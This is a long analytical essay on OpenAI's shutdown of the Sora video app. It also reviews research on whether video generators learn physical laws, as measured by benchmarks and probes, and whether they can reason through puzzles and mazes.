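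This is better evidence against Sora than its finances, because it concerns what the research was for. But conditions are easier to control in a simulation than in a real kitchen, and people in the robotics industry told 宋 that specialised robot models were still needed even with GPT's help. OpenAI also had a financial motive for merging the teams, since it had reportedly lost $10.9 billion in the previous quarter. The company says robotics is still part of its long-term plan, and Altman hopes to show a humanoid robot in 2027.

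Sora may yet return under other owners. In September The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Peebles and Katzenberg, a Hollywood producer, were founding a company to train video models for filmmakers. By October OpenAI was negotiating to let the start-up adapt and sell Sora in return for shares, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). They had not settled whether the start-up would receive the model's weights. OpenAI will gain from the deal even if $t$ is zero, provided the start-up runs Sora on chips that OpenAI could not have obtained itself.

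Other companies were also still finding money in video. The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* described a "quiet renaissance" in the business that autumn. OpenAI's losses show that a free social app was a poor way to sell video, but we can infer little from them about what a tool for professionals could earn.

### Was Sora the diversion or the casualty?

One reading of this history is that Sora was a diversion that OpenAI corrected. Another is that demand for coding tools cut short a long-term research programme. Supporters of the second reading can point out that the chips went to products, that OpenAI spoke of economic value, and that the company was under heavy commercial pressure. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) noted in April that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets that year as Anthropic gained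 ground.

They can also point to Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning and left in January 2026. Tworek wanted to study continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it knew. Hassabis considers this one of the main things AI still lacks. People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had refused his requests for more staff and compute. If the company was also turning down research like this, Sora's closure looks like part of a general narrowing of its work.

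But the same report gives a scientific reason for the refusal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the existing language-model architecture was more promising. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the claim that ChatGPT was displacing long-term research. He said such research still received most of the company's compute and included hundreds of projects started by researchers themselves. Chen and the unhappy employees could all be telling the truth, since a company can spend most of its compute on long-term research and nearly all of that research compute on language models.

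The second reading also treats coding tools as the commercial alternative to research. Brockman and Amodei see them as part of the research, because a model that writes good code can help build its successor. A chip that serves a paying programmer isn't training that successor, but the revenue can fund the training. In the formula, coding has both a high $t$ and a high $r$, so it is hard to see how Sora could have competed with it for scarce chips unless video was essential to AGI.

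The Sora app, then, does seem to have been a detour. It lost money, it used chips that OpenAI was short of, and making clips of celebrities for strangers is unlikely to have taught the company much about the physical world. The losses were small for OpenAI. At $1 million a day, a year of them would have come to about 0.3% of the $122 billion that, according to eWeek, the company had reportedly raised in a single round. Sora's use of scarce chips was a more serious problem, and the shortage also made any money the app might have earned less useful than Altman's reply implied.

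The research behind the app is harder to judge. The model that OpenAI cancelled in March was for a ChatGPT feature, so cancelling it doesn't prove by itself that the company gave up on long-term research. OpenAI kept the world simulation team for months after closing the app, and then decided that general models could do the job. That decision suggests that OpenAI now puts $t$ for robotics lower than it did in January, but a company under pressure to cut costs has a reason to reach that conclusion early. The surprised researchers who watched the dashboard knew that Sora hadn't improved the language models, but OpenAI had built Sora separately from those models, and it may have learned things about the physical world that nobody had tried to transfer.

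## Whether video generators learn how the physical world works

Outsiders can't inspect Sora's network, but they can test its videos and inspect published generators that work in much the same way. Some researchers measure whether generated videos obey physical laws, while others search the networks for information about depth, shape or motion. The videos still break simple laws of motion, although the networks contain a good deal of useful information about space.

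### Copying the nearest example

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained video generators on simulated clips of simple shapes moving in two dimensions. The simulator followed known physical laws and could produce any number of clips, so the researchers controlled exactly what the training data contained. They tested the models on clips within the range of the training data, clips outside it, and clips that combined familiar elements in new ways.

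The simplest law they tested was inertia. A ball that nothing pushes keeps moving at the same speed, and the model has to continue its motion from the opening frames. The correct rule needs only the last two positions:

$$x_{t+1}=2x_t-x_{t-1}$$

Here $x_t$ is the ball's position in frame $t$. A ball at 10 and then 13 moves on to 16, and the rule works for any other speed.

A model could do well without this rule by copying the closest training clip. In a made-up example, the clips show balls moving at speeds from 2.0 to 4.0 pixels a frame, in steps of 0.1. For a ball moving at 3.04 pixels a frame, the model copies the clip at 3.0, and after 20 frames the ball is 0.8 pixels out of place, too little to notice. For a ball moving at 6, it copies the clip at 4.0, and after 20 frames the ball is 40 pixels behind. Spacing the training speeds ten times more closely would make errors within the training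 range about ten times smaller, but the 40-pixel error would remain. Within the training range, copying therefore becomes harder to distinguish from knowing the law as the data grow.

The real models behaved much like this. As Kang and colleagues scaled them up, the models became essentially perfect inside the training range but kept failing outside it. The researchers concluded that the models were mimicking the closest training example rather than applying general rules. Colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, speed and shape. A model that had seen only red balls and blue squares might therefore turn a blue ball into a square. Colour has no effect on how an object moves, so it would not affect the predictions of a model that had learned the law.

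The models did better on new combinations of familiar elements, and they improved with scale. This is the most hopeful finding for large commercial generators, because internet video covers so many objects and speeds that most new scenes may recombine things the model has already seen. But general intelligence includes competence at unfamiliar tasks, and an agent that meets something truly new would be outside the range of the training data. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a commercial generator because they don't know what it trained on, so they can only check whether its videos are physically correct.

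### Comparing generated videos with real experiments

Motamed, Culp and colleagues tested this with filmed experiments in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, contains 66 experiments on solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. They ran each experiment twice and filmed it from three angles. A model receives a description and the last frame before the action starts, or up to three seconds of video if it accepts video, and must generate the next five seconds.

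The score depends on where things move, when they move, how much they move, and how closely the pixels match the real footage. To measure where things move, a program marks every area where something changed in each video, then divides the area marked in both videos by the area marked in either. If the real ball and the generated ball each cross 100 squares of a grid, and 60 of those squares are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43. Two real takes of the same experiment also differ, so the researchers compare this figure with the overlap between those takes. If that overlap is 0.86, the generated video scores 50% on this measure.

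The models they tested included the first Sora and systems from Runway and Pika. The researchers found physical understanding "severely limited, and unrelated to visual realism". Half a dozen models are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, and all of these models are now out of date. Still, the result shows that a convincing picture is a poor guide to whether the physics is right. The researchers did, however, think that models might be able to learn some physical principles from observation alone.

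Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the benchmark itself and found that some of the errors were in the test. Of its 198 reference videos, 69 came with unclear prompts. In one, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, but the prompt gave no idea of its speed, so a model couldn't know whether it would reach the duck. Another 59 videos, with some overlap between the groups, contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. The researchers rewrote the prompts, removed the stray movement and gave each video its own score:

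$$s_n=\frac14\left[\min\!\left(1,\frac{r_n^{\mathrm{MSE}}}{v_n^{\mathrm{MSE}}}\right)+\sum_{M}\min\!\left(1,\frac{v_n^{M}}{r_n^{M}}\right)\right]$$

- $s_n$ is the score for video $n$, from 0 to 1.
- $M$ stands for the three measures of overlap: where things move, where and when, and where and how much.
- $v_n^{M}$ is the overlap between the generated video and the real one.
- $r_n^{M}$ is the overlap between the two real takes.
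- $\mathrm{MSE}$ is the average squared difference between pixels. Its fraction is the other way up because a smaller difference is better.

The second real recording of each experiment would score 100 on this scale. Of the six models tested, xAI's Grok Imagine scored highest with 34.8, followed by HunyuanVideo 1.5 with 33.4 and Wan 2.2 with 32.2. Sora 2 scored 26.5. Wan 2.2 had ranked first under the original rules, which suggests small differences on the old leaderboard meant little.

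Newer models do clearly better. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), a paper from Yonsei University and Microsoft Research Asia, lists scores of 39.8 for MiniMax H3 and 42.7 for Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Super. But even the higher score is less than half that of a repeated experiment.

Sora 2's results show how much factors other than physics can affect the score. With the original prompts, it scored 40.6 in October 2025, soon after its release, and 15.7 in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues ran extra tests to make sure the drop was real, but its cause is unknown. Better prompts raised the April score to 26.5, largely by keeping the camera still. If the camera drifts, almost every pixel changes, and the video loses most of its marks even if the ball bounces perfectly.

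Comparing a generated video with the real one can also count a physically possible outcome as an error. For example, a stack of blocks might fall to the left in the real video and to the right in the generated one. Measuring whether the generated video obeys a physical law avoids this problem.

### Forty laws and eight generators

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, took this approach with 40 tasks. In one of them, a ball leaves the ground at 45 degrees and lands at the same level. Without air resistance, its greatest height should be a quarter of the distance it covers, whatever its speed. A program tracks the ball, measures both in pixels and calculates the error and the score:

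$$e=\left|\frac{H}{R}-\frac14\right|,\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+e/0.1}$$

$H$ is the height and $R$ is the distance. If the ball rises 30 pixels and travels 100, the error $e$ is 0.05 and the score $s$ is 0.67. The throwing task averages this score with another for the shape and steadiness of the flight. Many of the other tasks also combine two scores.

A separate AI model that can interpret images rates each video from 0 to 100 on whether its objects persist and whether the required event is visible. This rating makes up 15% of the final mark, and the physics score makes up the other 85%. If the rating is below 80, the physics score adds nothing to the mark.

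The researchers gave eight generators the same opening images and prompts, and each made four videos per task, 1,280 in all. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.8 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.9 and Cosmos 3 Super with 42.5. The other five scored between 19 and 38. None of the eight came from Google, OpenAI or Kling, so the results may understate what the best generators can do.

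The averages for each type of phenomenon differ widely:

| Type of phenomenon | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | All eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid levels and floating | 74 | 85 | 68 |
| Sandpiles and outflow | 69 | 58 | 51 |
| Pendulums | 72 | 67 | 50 |
| Surface tension and thick liquids | 55 | 66 | 45 |
| Light, shadows and perspective | 64 | 55 | 40 |
| Rolling, friction and balance | 50 | 58 | 40 |
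| Electricity and magnetism | 48 | 49 | 32 |
| Falling, throwing and colliding | 46 | 47 | 28 |
| Freezing and melting | 62 | 26 | 20 |

Falling, throwing and colliding rank near the bottom, which is surprising because few events can be more common in training footage. A dropped ball should fall three times as far in the second of three equal time intervals as in the first, and five times as far in the third. Every free-fall video passed the screening, so the ball was visible and fell without vanishing, but the eight models averaged only 26.6 on this task and the best scored 34.5. Slow-motion clips in the training data don't explain the low scores, because slowing a fall evenly leaves the ratios unchanged.

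The models did best when the answer was a stable arrangement. Water in connected vessels should settle at the same level in each, and all eight models scored above 93 on this. Unlike acceleration, matching water levels can be seen in a single photograph.

The results on the melting tasks hint at the copying that Kang and colleagues found. When floating ice melts, the water level should stay the same, and Seedance scored 95.6 on this task while no other model scored above 15. If the ice has a stone frozen inside it, the level should drop slightly, because the sunken stone displaces less water than it did when the ice was holding it up. Every model, including Seedance, scored zero for physics on this second task. Seedance may have learned that the level stays the same when ice melts, but not why. However, the program also gives a zero when it can't make the measurement, so this is only a guess.

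Gao and colleagues checked their measurements on 480 simple animations that they had drawn to obey the laws, and these scored 97.5 on average. They also asked people to rate individual videos for physical correctness on a five-point scale. When two videos came from the same task, the automatic scores and the human ratings ranked them the same way in 52% of cases. Different people's ratings agreed with each other only slightly more often, in 57% of cases, so human judgement is a weak standard for this kind of accuracy.

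Low marks don't always mean a model got a physical law wrong. Only 57% of videos for the ten hardest tasks passed the screening, compared with 89% for the easiest tasks. In many of the failures, the experiment never properly took place.

Zidan and colleagues summarise work of this kind as showing that video models capture regularities that correlate with physics but do not enforce its laws. This seems right, though most uses don't require strict enforcement. A robot can put a cup on a table with a slightly wrong value for gravity, but it needs a more accurate one to catch the cup.

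### What a probe can show

A network may hold information that its videos don't reveal, and researchers can look for it with probes like those they used on Othello-GPT. The simplest probe is a weighted sum of the activations at one layer:

$$\hat y=w\cdot h+b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are the numbers the probe learns, and $\hat y$ is its estimate of a known quantity, such as the speed of a ball. If the estimates are accurate for new clips, that layer contains the speed in a form easy to read.

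A probe can recover the speed even if the network didn't work it out, because some quantities are easy to read from the input itself. For example, a camera might take pictures one pixel high and 100 wide, with a single bright pixel where the ball is. Multiplying each pixel's brightness by its place in the row and adding the results gives the ball's position exactly, without any network. Researchers therefore compare a probe's accuracy with that of probes trained on an untrained network or on earlier layers.

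A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information, which is why the Othello researchers edited the activations as well. A failed probe is hard to interpret too, since the network may encode the information in a form the probe can't detect.

### Motion inside video encoders

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. Both models are encoders, not video generators. V-JEPA 2 was trained by latent prediction and VideoMAEv2 by filling in hidden pixels. The researchers chose not to study diffusion models because these spread computation over many denoising steps, which makes it harder to locate representations in the network.

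In the early layers of V-JEPA 2, probes did little better than chance at distinguishing possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone. Their accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the network, then declined towards the output. A ball's direction of motion became readable at the same depth, whereas its speed was readable from the earliest layers.

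In the layers where the jump occurs, the researchers also blocked attention between patches that were close together in space and time. The direction probe's score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.97 to 0.14. Accuracy on impossible events fell from 78% to 62%, while recognition of still images hardly changed. This is better evidence than a probe alone because it shows that these layers help the network process motion in particular.

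In V-JEPA 2, the activations that encode direction of motion and those that separate possible from impossible events overlapped no more than chance would predict. To change the encoded direction, the researchers had to adjust dozens of components together. The network therefore doesn't seem to work like a physics engine, the part of a video game that stores each object's velocity once and uses it for every calculation. A network organised like this could easily be right about one physical question and wrong about a closely related one.

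The largest version of VideoMAEv2 showed a similar jump, although smaller versions did not reliably. Yet VideoMAEv2 did barely better than untrained networks in the surprise test by Garrido and colleagues, which used the model's own prediction errors. The new probes had the advantage of learning from labelled examples of impossible events. A network trained on pixels can apparently hold information about what is possible even when its prediction errors don't show it. Joseph and colleagues leave open whether this also applies to diffusion models.

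### Turning a generator into a perception model

In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained the video generator Wan 2.1 for perception and called the result GenCeption. Wan starts from noise and takes 50 steps, whereas GenCeption starts from the latent of an existing clip and runs the transformer once. The prompt names the task, and the decoder turns the output into a video that shows the answer. For depth, the video is greyscale, and the brightness of each point shows how far away it is. GenCeption can also outline an object that the user describes, estimate which way surfaces face, and trace the camera's movement. With a small addition to the network, it can locate a person's joints in three dimensions.

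Most of the training clips were computer-generated, including 7,500 of animated people. To compare Wan with other pretrained networks, the researchers trained V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 to estimate depth from the same 7,500 clips, and tested all of them on three other collections:

| Pretrained network | Parameters | Average error in depth |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.6 billion | 28.1% |
| VideoMAEv2, smaller | 0.6 billion | 17.5% |
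| VideoMAEv2, larger | 1 billion | 15.4% |
| Wan 2.1, smaller | 1.3 billion | 12.2% |
| Wan 2.1, larger | 14 billion | 9.3% |

An error of 12% would put a wall 10 metres away about 1.2 metres out of place. The researchers take these results as suggestive evidence that learning to generate video is what makes Wan's features so good, but the comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the networks had trained on different videos and Wan is larger than its rivals. The V-JEPA tested here is the 2024 version, not V-JEPA 2. Size can't explain why it did so much worse than VideoMAEv2, which is smaller. The task probably can, because depth estimation needs a value for every point in the picture, and latent prediction lets an encoder discard that kind of detail. Generators have the advantage in this test, much as V-JEPA 2 did when the task was to move a robot arm.

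Another comparison shows more clearly that Wan had learned something useful. When the researchers started from random weights instead of Wan's, the network hardly improved with training. The more of Wan's layers they kept, the better it did. The 7,500 clips alone were not enough to train the network to estimate depth, so most of that ability must have come from Wan's earlier training in generating video from captions.

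Wang and colleagues also report that GenCeption performs comparably to leading specialised models with 7 to 500 times less training data. It used about 1.2 million frames, including those from three public data sets, while the specialised models D4RT and VGGT-Ω used about 86 million and 600 million. But these figures cover only the last stage of training, which uses clips with known answers, and leave out all the video that Wan had already learned from. The specialised models also started from pretrained networks, so it is hard to say which approach used less data overall.

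The larger version's average error of 7.1% falls between VGGT-Ω's 6.7% and D4RT's 8.2%, but it has about 14 times as many parameters as either. GenCeption scored 76.4 on one test of outlining objects from a description, compared with 64.5 for Meta's SAM 3 working with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but its error in estimating how the camera had turned was more than three times D4RT's. It also produced good results for animals and robots after depth training that included only people, though the researchers show this with examples and don't measure it.

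This is good support for part of the representation claim, because learning to generate video gave Wan information about space that another vision system could use. The paper also claims strong evidence for a universal "world model" inside video generators, but none of its tasks tests prediction of what will happen next, and a system can estimate exactly how far away a ball is without being able to predict how it will fall.

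### How a model can know the scene and get the event wrong

GenCeption uses Wan 2.1, whose successor, Wan 2.2, scored only 36 out of 100 in the tests by Gao and colleagues. The two results are easier to reconcile given the difference between the tasks. GenCeption estimates depth from an existing clip. If a camera recorded the clip, the events in it already follow physical laws, and the network only has to describe them. A generator has to produce the events itself, and at the start of denoising it has almost nothing but noise to work from.

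The training objective also puts much more weight on the scene than on what happens in it. A ball 40 pixels across covers about 0.14% of a 1280 by 720 pixel frame. Drawing it in the wrong place changes at most 0.27% of the frame, while getting the perspective wrong changes most of it. Generators work on latents rather than pixels, but the proportions are similar. Every frame of every clip also trains the network on perspective, while only some clips show anything falling. A network trained this way will probably learn geometry long before it learns acceleration.

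Physical knowledge can also be present in one part of a system and have little effect on another. In *One Model, Two Physical Stories*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) found an example in Cosmos 3 Super, which can answer questions in text as well as generate video. In one set-up, a cube rests on a 25-degree ramp. It should slide if the coefficient of friction is below the tangent of 25 degrees, about 0.47, and stay still if it is higher. The researchers gave the model the coefficient and asked what would happen. Across this and three other set-ups, it answered all 22 questions correctly in text.

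But in its videos, the cube stayed still in all 24 clips with low friction, where it should have slid, and in all 24 with high friction. Half of the clips were right only because the cube never moved. In another set-up, someone pushes a cube across a table, and the distance it slides should depend on its starting speed. When the cube moved, it typically slid about ten times its own width, whatever speed the prompt gave.

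Describing the outcome in the prompt affected the clips much more than stating its cause. When the prompt described the cube's slide down the ramp moment by moment, the cube slid in six of eight clips. A pendulum swung in six or seven of eight clips under accurate prompts, but in only three when the prompt falsely said it would hang still. So the worry that an apple falls because the prompt mentions falling was justified, at least for this model. In the other set-ups, even the detailed prompts rarely made objects move the right distance.

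Part of the explanation is that Cosmos 3 Super keeps understanding and generation mostly separate. It has about 31 billion parameters for each and only 1.6 billion that both share. The generating part can draw on the understanding part through attention, but the researchers found little sign that it could turn a number into the right motion. Captions seldom mention a coefficient of friction, so it may have had few chances to learn. The correct answers could also have come from physics textbooks, so they aren't evidence that watching video taught the model about friction.

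Zidan and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model can learn how an environment works by watching or has to intervene in it. A film of a cube at rest on a ramp doesn't show how slippery the ramp would have to be for the cube to move, but someone who can change the surface can quickly find out.

*World Models Need a Physical Registry* tries a less drastic remedy, which is to give the generator extra tokens for a forecast of the coming frames. In a standard generator, the same tokens carry both the scene's appearance and its motion, and the paper suggests that this may leave no clear place for a forecast. A JEPA model supplies the initial forecast, and the generator is trained to bring the extra tokens closer to the encoding of the actual frames. After training on data without the Physics-IQ videos, the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 Nano improved from 37.3 to 43.6 on Physics-IQ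 Verified, slightly above the published score of the 64-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 Super.

In another experiment the score rose more, from 41.3 to 51.2, but the generator had trained on the same physical experiments filmed from a different angle. The result is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar events. In the same experiment, extra tokens without a forecast lowered the score to 39.0, so the gain did not come from the additional capacity.

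This result gives some support to both sides of the argument about pixels. The generator improved because a network trained by latent prediction supplied a rough forecast, as LeCun would hope. But the generator could also turn that forecast into better video, which suggests that at least some of the impossible events come from how generators are trained and are not an unavoidable result of generating pixels.

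## Whether video generators can reason

Solving a maze takes no knowledge of gravity or friction, so a video generator that shows a ball falling incorrectly might still solve one. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) argued that Google's Veo 3 can solve mazes and many other visual problems zero-shot, without training on examples of the task. They proposed that a video generator can work through a problem frame by frame. They called this chain-of-frames, after chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

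### A maze in 192 frames

In the maze test, the first frame shows a maze with white corridors, a red circle at the start and a green circle at the goal. The prompt describes how the red circle "slides smoothly along the white path" and stops on the green circle. Veo then generates eight seconds of video at 24 frames a second, or 192 frames. If the analogy with chain-of-thought holds, each frame is like a line in a written solution, moving the circle a little further along a corridor from where the previous frame left it.

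In a correct video, the circle ends up on the goal without ever crossing a wall. The last frame shows only where the circle ended up, so a video in which it passed through a wall can end with the same frame as a correct one. A generator can also do things that a person with a pencil can't, such as removing a wall or drawing a second red circle at the goal. Wiedemer and his colleagues therefore used a program to check the circle's whole path.

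### What Veo 3 could do

Wiedemer and colleagues generated 18,384 videos. For 62 of the tasks, they made 12 videos each and judged the results themselves. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph in all 12 videos and drove a robot to a marked area in seven. It led a mouse through a maze to some cheese in two, and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in one. The researchers take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, which is a generous standard because one success in 12 may be luck.

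They measured seven other tasks more carefully, including mazes. On mazes of five squares by five, Veo 3 found a legal path in at least one of ten attempts for 78% of mazes, while Veo 2, released about half a year earlier, managed 14%. This is fast progress, but the best of ten attempts makes a model look more reliable than it is. If a model solves a maze with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

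$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 14% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 78% of the time. Some mazes are harder than others, so Veo 3's average success rate on a single attempt may have been higher than 14%, but the 78% doesn't show that it was. On another task, Veo 3 had to line up all the animals in a picture, and in up to 93% of cases at least one of ten attempts contained the right number of animals. There were always between one and nine animals, so at least one of ten random guesses in that range would have been right 69% of the time.

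Veo 3 also did much better than Veo 2 at completing a pattern so that its two halves mirrored each other, where one wrong square counted as a failure. But rewording the prompt changed Veo 3's success rate by up to 40 percentage points on recognisable shapes and 64 on random patterns. It could complete visual analogies that involved a change of colour or size, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the one in three expected from guessing, which suggests a systematic error.

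A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) judged the same model, Veo 3, less favourably in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* Five experts chose problems in 12 categories, from counting and geometry to medical images, and wrote prompts that avoided hinting at the answer. The researchers made six videos for each prompt and rated them good, moderate or bad. Veo 3 could follow a short path with few turnings, though not every time. On longer routes with many branches it took wrong turns, and in one grid puzzle it kept drifting towards an eye-catching square in the middle instead of following the required steps. Guo and colleagues concluded that video models were "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, is small and many of its ratings are matters of judgement, but if Veo 3 can manage two or three steps and fails at ten, that would also explain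 why it did so much better on simple tasks than on sorting or graph problems.

### Right answers by illegal routes

Wiedemer and his colleagues judged some tasks themselves, including one to get a walnut out of an aquarium. In 11 of 12 videos, somebody fetched it with a tool, but in 10 of those 11, something passed through the glass.

*VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such results are on 50 tasks in which the process matters, using one video per task from each of Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. Veo 3.1 solved 66% of the tasks and Sora 2 solved 70% when judged by the last frame, but 30% and 24% when judged by the whole video. More than half of each model's apparent successes therefore contained a mistake along the way, which the researchers call outcome-hacking.

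For their full benchmark of 309 problems, they sampled frames from each video and asked GPT-5 to judge them against this rule:

$$\mathrm{pass}(V)=\big[\exists f\in\hat V_r:\ f\sim t\,\big]\ \wedge\ \big[\forall f\in\hat V_r:\ f\sim c\,\big]$$

- $\hat V_r$ is the set of frames taken from video $V$ at a rate of $r$ frames a second.
- $f\sim t$ means that frame $f$ achieves the goal, such as a circle resting on the exit.
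- $f\sim c$ means that frame $f$ breaks none of the task's rules, such as staying out of the walls.
- $\exists$ means "for at least one", $\forall$ means "for every", and $\wedge$ means "and".

At one frame a second, Sora 2 passed 23.3% of the time, Veo 3.1 20.3% and the open model Wan 2.2 7.7%. The results by type of problem were uneven:

| Type of problem | Sora 2 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
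| Mathematics and knowledge questions | 58.3% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Mazes, chess, noughts and crosses, Sudoku | 42.5% | 20.0% | 11.3% |
| Handling objects and following maps | 15.1% | 41.0% | 21.2% |
| Moving shapes, remembering a scene | 10.4% | 22.2% | 4.0% |
| Physics experiments and games | 9.4% | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| Dice, rotating cubes, jigsaws | 4.0% | 10.7% | 1.3% |

These figures depend on how often frames are sampled. A circle can cross a thin wall between two sampled frames, and when Li and colleagues doubled the sampling rate to two frames a second, Veo 3.1's score fell to 15.4%. AI judges are also inconsistent. When Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VBVR-Pro*, had six of them rate the same videos again, between 55% and 93% of the scores changed, though by at most 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size are too small to explain a drop from 70% to 24%.

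Repeated attempts helped here too. With eight attempts per problem, Sora 2 produced at least one fully correct video for 58.6% of problems. If all the problems had been equally hard, a 23.3% success rate per attempt would have given 88%. The shortfall means that Sora 2 hardly ever succeeds on many of the problems, and sampling more videos won't fix that.

### Solutions written into the prompt

Sora 2 did best on mathematics and knowledge questions, even though these have little to do with watching the world, and worst on dice and cubes. Li and his colleagues credit its ability to render text and to reason, but a hidden language model would produce the same pattern.

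This is a real possibility, because companies often use a language model to expand users' short prompts into detailed descriptions like those the generator was trained on. If the language model is also given the first frame, it may solve the puzzle and put the solution in the prompt, so that the generator only has to draw it. Wiedemer and his colleagues acknowledge that the service they used to run Veo rewrites prompts in this way. They think the language model probably solved the Sudokus that Veo 3 completed correctly in eight of 12 videos. To check whether a language model could also have solved the other tasks, they gave the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading language model at the time. It couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or the robot's route. This is good evidence that a rewriter didn't solve those tasks outright, although it may still have supplied useful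 hints.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Enhancement*, tested the effect of rewriting directly. Several of them work on the video generator Kling. They trained a small model called Vid-PRE, which can read both text and images, to study the first frame, work out the solution and write a new prompt that spells it out. One part of its training reward depended on whether the steps in the prompt would really solve the problem. They then compared three versions of Wan on V-ReasonBench, a set of 327 problems:

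| Generator | Original prompt | Wan's own rewriter | Vid-PRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 26.7% | not tested | 44.5% |
| Wan 2.5 | 31.3% | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| Wan 2.6 Flash | 32.1% | 39.5% | 52.6% |

The generators were the same in every column, so the improvement came from the text. On spatial problems Wan 2.2 went from 1.3% to 36.3%, so nearly all of its successes depended on a solution supplied in the text. Anyone who tests a commercial generator with its rewriter switched on is therefore testing two models at once and can't tell which one did the reasoning.

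But the text doesn't explain all of the results. With the original prompts, Wan 2.2 still solved 45% of the pattern-completion problems. On structured problems, such as Sudoku and arithmetic, Vid-PRE raised Wan's score only from 29.3% to 33.9%, either because Vid-PRE often failed to find the answer or because Wan couldn't draw it. V-ReasonBench also scores only the last frame, so some of the successes in every column may have involved illegal steps.

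### Training a generator on puzzles

One way to rule out the rewriter is to change only the video network, as *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) does. Its collection, VBVR, uses programs to draw 150 kinds of puzzle and animate the correct solutions. The paper trains Wan 2.2 on up to 500,000 of these clips, covering 100 kinds of puzzle. It then tests the model on new examples of 50 of those kinds and on the 50 kinds left out of training.

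Another program scores each video, with credit for partial success. In one puzzle, a dot has to fetch a key and take it to a door of the same colour. Moving through the maze counts for 30% of the score, collecting the key for 35%, reaching the door for 25%, and doing these in the right order for 10%. A model can therefore score 0.5 without solving half the puzzles.

People scored 0.974, Sora 2 scored 0.546, Veo 3.1 scored 0.480 and the original Wan 2.2 scored 0.371. Training raised Wan's score to 0.685, and its score on unseen puzzles from 0.329 to 0.610. This is the best evidence so far that a video network can learn something like a general method, because only the network changed and it improved on puzzles it had not practised. However, the score stopped improving after the first 200,000 clips. The researchers suspect that the design of current generators holds them back.

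The trained model also gave some right answers by the wrong method. In one puzzle, it was supposed to try pieces in a gap one at a time, cross out those that didn't fit and stop at the one that did. It produced plausible-looking trial and error that didn't match how it had arrived at the piece.

Xu and colleagues followed this with 300 kinds of puzzle, many of them harder. The original Wan 2.2 scored 0.182 on the new test. The trained version scored 0.670, and 0.532 on unseen puzzles. Models trained on these puzzles also improved on seven benchmarks built by other groups, often by more than 20 percentage points, so they learned more than the visual style of one puzzle set.

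Google's Nano Banana Pro, an image generator, scored highest on the new test among models without this training. Its score was 0.564, compared with 0.499 for the video generator Seedance 2.0 and 0.309 for Veo 3.1, so many of the puzzles evidently don't need video. But on the unseen puzzles that involved moving or turning something, Seedance scored 0.588 and Nano Banana Pro 0.243. Video seems to help most when the answer depends on tracking an object as it changes position.

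Xu and colleagues also tested how much text matters, using a model that alternates between writing a sentence and drawing a picture as it solves a puzzle. When they trained it with meaningless filler in place of the sentences, its score fell only from 0.638 to 0.629. When they kept the sentences but trained it with a single picture instead of a series, its score fell to 0.527. So a model trained on such puzzles can work through them mostly in pictures. Commercial video generators may still rely on a rewriter, since they haven't had the same training and the experiment used a different kind of model.

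### Where the solution forms

Most current video generators denoise all the frames together, so they can't literally work out the first second of a solution and then the next, as the name "chain-of-frames" suggests. In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked inside the version of Wan 2.2 trained on VBVR to see when the answer appears.

At each denoising step, they calculated what the finished clip would be if the network's current output were exactly right. In the notation used earlier for flow matching, where $x_t$ is the noisy latent and $u_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction from noise to clip, this is

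$$\hat x_1=x_t+(1-t)\,u_\theta(x_t,c,t)$$

The decoder turns $\hat x_1$ into a video. In the early steps of a maze problem, the video shows several faint paths at once. The wrong ones fade over the following steps until one is left. In noughts and crosses, several squares light up before only one remains. The researchers examined 200 examples by hand and saw several candidates at once in 72% of them. They call this process chain-of-steps and compare it to a search that explores many branches and prunes them.

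The faint paths could also come from averaging. As with the pushed ball, the network's first estimate is an average of the possible endings, so when a circle might take either of two routes, both appear faintly. Any uncertain generator should therefore show several candidates early on, whether or not it is reasoning. Wang and colleagues reply that the candidates are sensible moves rather than blur, and that there are more of them after training on puzzles. But an average of sensible moves would look like that too.

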